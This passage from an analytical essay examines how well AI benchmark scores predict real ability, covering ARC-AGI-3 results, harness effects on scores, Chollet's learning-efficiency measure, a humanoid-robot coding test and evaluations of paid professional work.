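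A tiny model provides better evidence that preparation can raise these scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public competition leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winning entry scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard. The model is too small for anyone to take its score as a sign of broad ability, since GPT-3 had more than 2,000 times as many parameters.

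Preparation can also be built into the software around a model, which the foundation calls a harness. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the foundation's games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Training a system specifically for the tested tasks makes its scores a poor guide to untested ones, even when every score is accurate. Suppose a claim covers 100 equally weighted kinds of task, a benchmark tests ten of them, and a system scores 60% on all 100. The developer then trains it for the ten tested kinds, and its score on those rises to 95% while the rest stay at 60%. The benchmark score of 95% is accurate, but the average across all 100 kinds is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%. Before the extra training, readers could generalise from the ten kinds because they were typical of the 100. If the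 developer had prepared the system equally for all 100, the benchmark would still be a fair guide.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the foundation, proposed a measure that takes preparation into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. The central part of his formula is

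generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the part of a solution that the training examples don't already contain. Chollet measures all three quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. He then takes a weighted average over a set of tasks and different ways of training for them.

Suppose three systems reach the same standard at a new game, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. For each system, the ratio is the difficulty of what it had to work out divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. The first has a difficulty of 0.5, prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The second differs only in needing four times as much experience, so its ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The third had most of the solution built in, with prior knowledge of 0.8,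 experience of 0.1 and only 0.1 left to work out, so its ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, which is also true of Legg and Hutter's. Outsiders also can't estimate a commercial model's prior knowledge without knowing its training data. And because Chollet's measure averages over a weighted set of tasks, anyone using it still has to state a target distribution.

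Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". This objection, like the one they make to economically valuable work, is mostly about the word "general". Their own proposal also measures learning, but they want AI to start with strong assumptions about the world and don't propose deducting anything for prior knowledge. A system that learns a new game quickly because it already knows hundreds of similar ones would do well on their measure and worse on Chollet's.

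The better measure depends on the question. An employer who needs a job done has little reason to care how much training the system had. Learning efficiency matters more to someone predicting how the system will do on tasks its developer never considered, because it won't have had extensive preparation for them.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the foundation's attempt to put Chollet's idea into practice. It consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation has made 25 of the games public, uses 55 others to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for a competition. The hidden games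 are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / system's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 actions and a system needs 20, it scores 25% for that level, and with 100 actions it scores 1%. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1/15 to 5/15, rising with difficulty. A system that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and got no further would score 6.7%.

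Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The games are not a random sample of new tasks, so low scores on them may understate how well models do on new tasks in general.

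The number of actions also captures only part of Chollet's measure, because it leaves out reasoning between moves and prior training. A model that has practised on a million similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen such a game if both need the same number of moves.

### The rise from 0.50% to 99.9%

At release, the best model from a leading developer scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The table gives results on the hidden games used for commercial models. Faisal is the only source for the December figures.

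| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In March, no breadth score could have predicted the level of these results, because nobody had measured how hard the games were for AI. High scores elsewhere had still raised expectations. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Even scores on closely related benchmarks were a poor guide to performance on the games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2,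 the latter being three times its score on the games.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from results on an early preview of the games that systems good at fixed puzzles could not learn on their own. Within months, that was no longer a safe description of leading models. Low scores on a new family of tasks show that success hasn't carried over to it yet, but they are weak evidence about later models.

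Of these results, the March one comes closest to a test on a new family of tasks. Three games had been public since the previous July, but developers had little time to prepare for the full set. By September, developers had known the format for at least six months. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, and outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the training data. The games suit such training because a computer can check whether a player has won.

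Specialised systems show that preparation can work. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, above Astra's score with the Standard harness, although the two systems played different hidden games. But preparing only for the public games may not help much. A prize-winning entrant told ARC Prize that results on those games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard.

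Astra's results are impressive even if OpenAI did prepare it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules, although before the launch it had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it solved. Scores can therefore jump when a model begins to understand more of the games, which may explain part of the steep rise.

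### Why the harness matters

Astra's two scores differ because the model could retain different information in each setup. The Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and let the model choose which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter preserved that reasoning and condensed long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
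|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and reasoning effort, so specifying only the model would not have been enough to predict its score. With the Standard harness, it did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Higher effort did not always cost more, either. The Standard run cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at maximum effort.

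OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. On the public games, retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings in its own products. In reply, ARC Prize told The Decoder that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). It now publishes results both with and without such settings.

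Each side is right about a different claim. The Provider Adapter result is the relevant one for a company that will use Astra with those memory features. The Standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, but those conditions can disadvantage a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The memory features contain no advice about the games, so using them is much less like special preparation than using the Duke harness.

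Comparing scores from different harnesses is wrong on either view. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. But its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. Testing that claim requires results on other kinds of work, because high scores on the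 games can't establish it.

### Controlling a humanoid robot

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes one such test, which appeared in November 2026. Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. Each model had five practice runs per job and could save instructions for itself, then was tested in scenes with changed layouts and lighting. Scores included partial credit. These jobs are very different from the mostly text-based tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, although some developers may have trained their models on robot control.

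Seven of the nine models can be compared with the index results reported in earlier sections.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (first) | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 48.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 53.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 29.1 |

The seven models form 21 pairs, one of which is tied on the index. In 18 of the other 20, the model with the higher index score also controlled the robot better. This is evidence that the ranking carries over to an unfamiliar kind of task, though it is based on only seven models from two developers, and their settings may have differed between the tests.

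The index would have been far less useful for predicting what the robot could do. All nine models earned full marks for steering it through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, so the ranking would have been no use to a household that wanted help with laundry. In 90 dishwasher trials, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. Even GPT-6.2 Astra completed only 61 of its 100 trials.

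### Results on paid work

To test claims about paid work, evaluators can use tasks that people have done for money. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's result with a person's, without knowing which was which. They rated the result from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the person's in just under half of the comparisons.

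The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, came out a month later. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including video, design and architecture work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Both results are more than a year old and come from much weaker systems than today's, but they still show how much the choice and marking of tasks can matter. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were typically longer and involved more kinds of file than GDPval's tasks, and judges compared the results with work that a paying client had already accepted. A reader could have concluded from GDPval alone that AI was close to matching professionals, or from the Remote Labor Index alone that it could do almost none of their work.

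Recent figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra. That gain could take a model from 40% to about 46% or from 90% to about 96%, which would mean very different things to an employer.

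OpenAI's other results put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the Intelligence Index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, Astra led by 5.5 points with partial credit. Its score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Astra also passed more than twice as often as Fable on a set of legal assignments, where a serious factual error such as an invented citation reduces the main score for an assignment to zero. OpenAI chose which results to announce, so they don't show that Astra is better at professional work in general. If they are accurate, though, a law firm that chose the index leader would have ended up with the weaker model for these assignments.

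A score also depends on how strictly evaluators mark repeated attempts. On a test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI. If every question had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, this would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. The single-attempt figure is more useful to a firm that checks every answer, and the five-attempt figure to one that needs the same question answered correctly every time.
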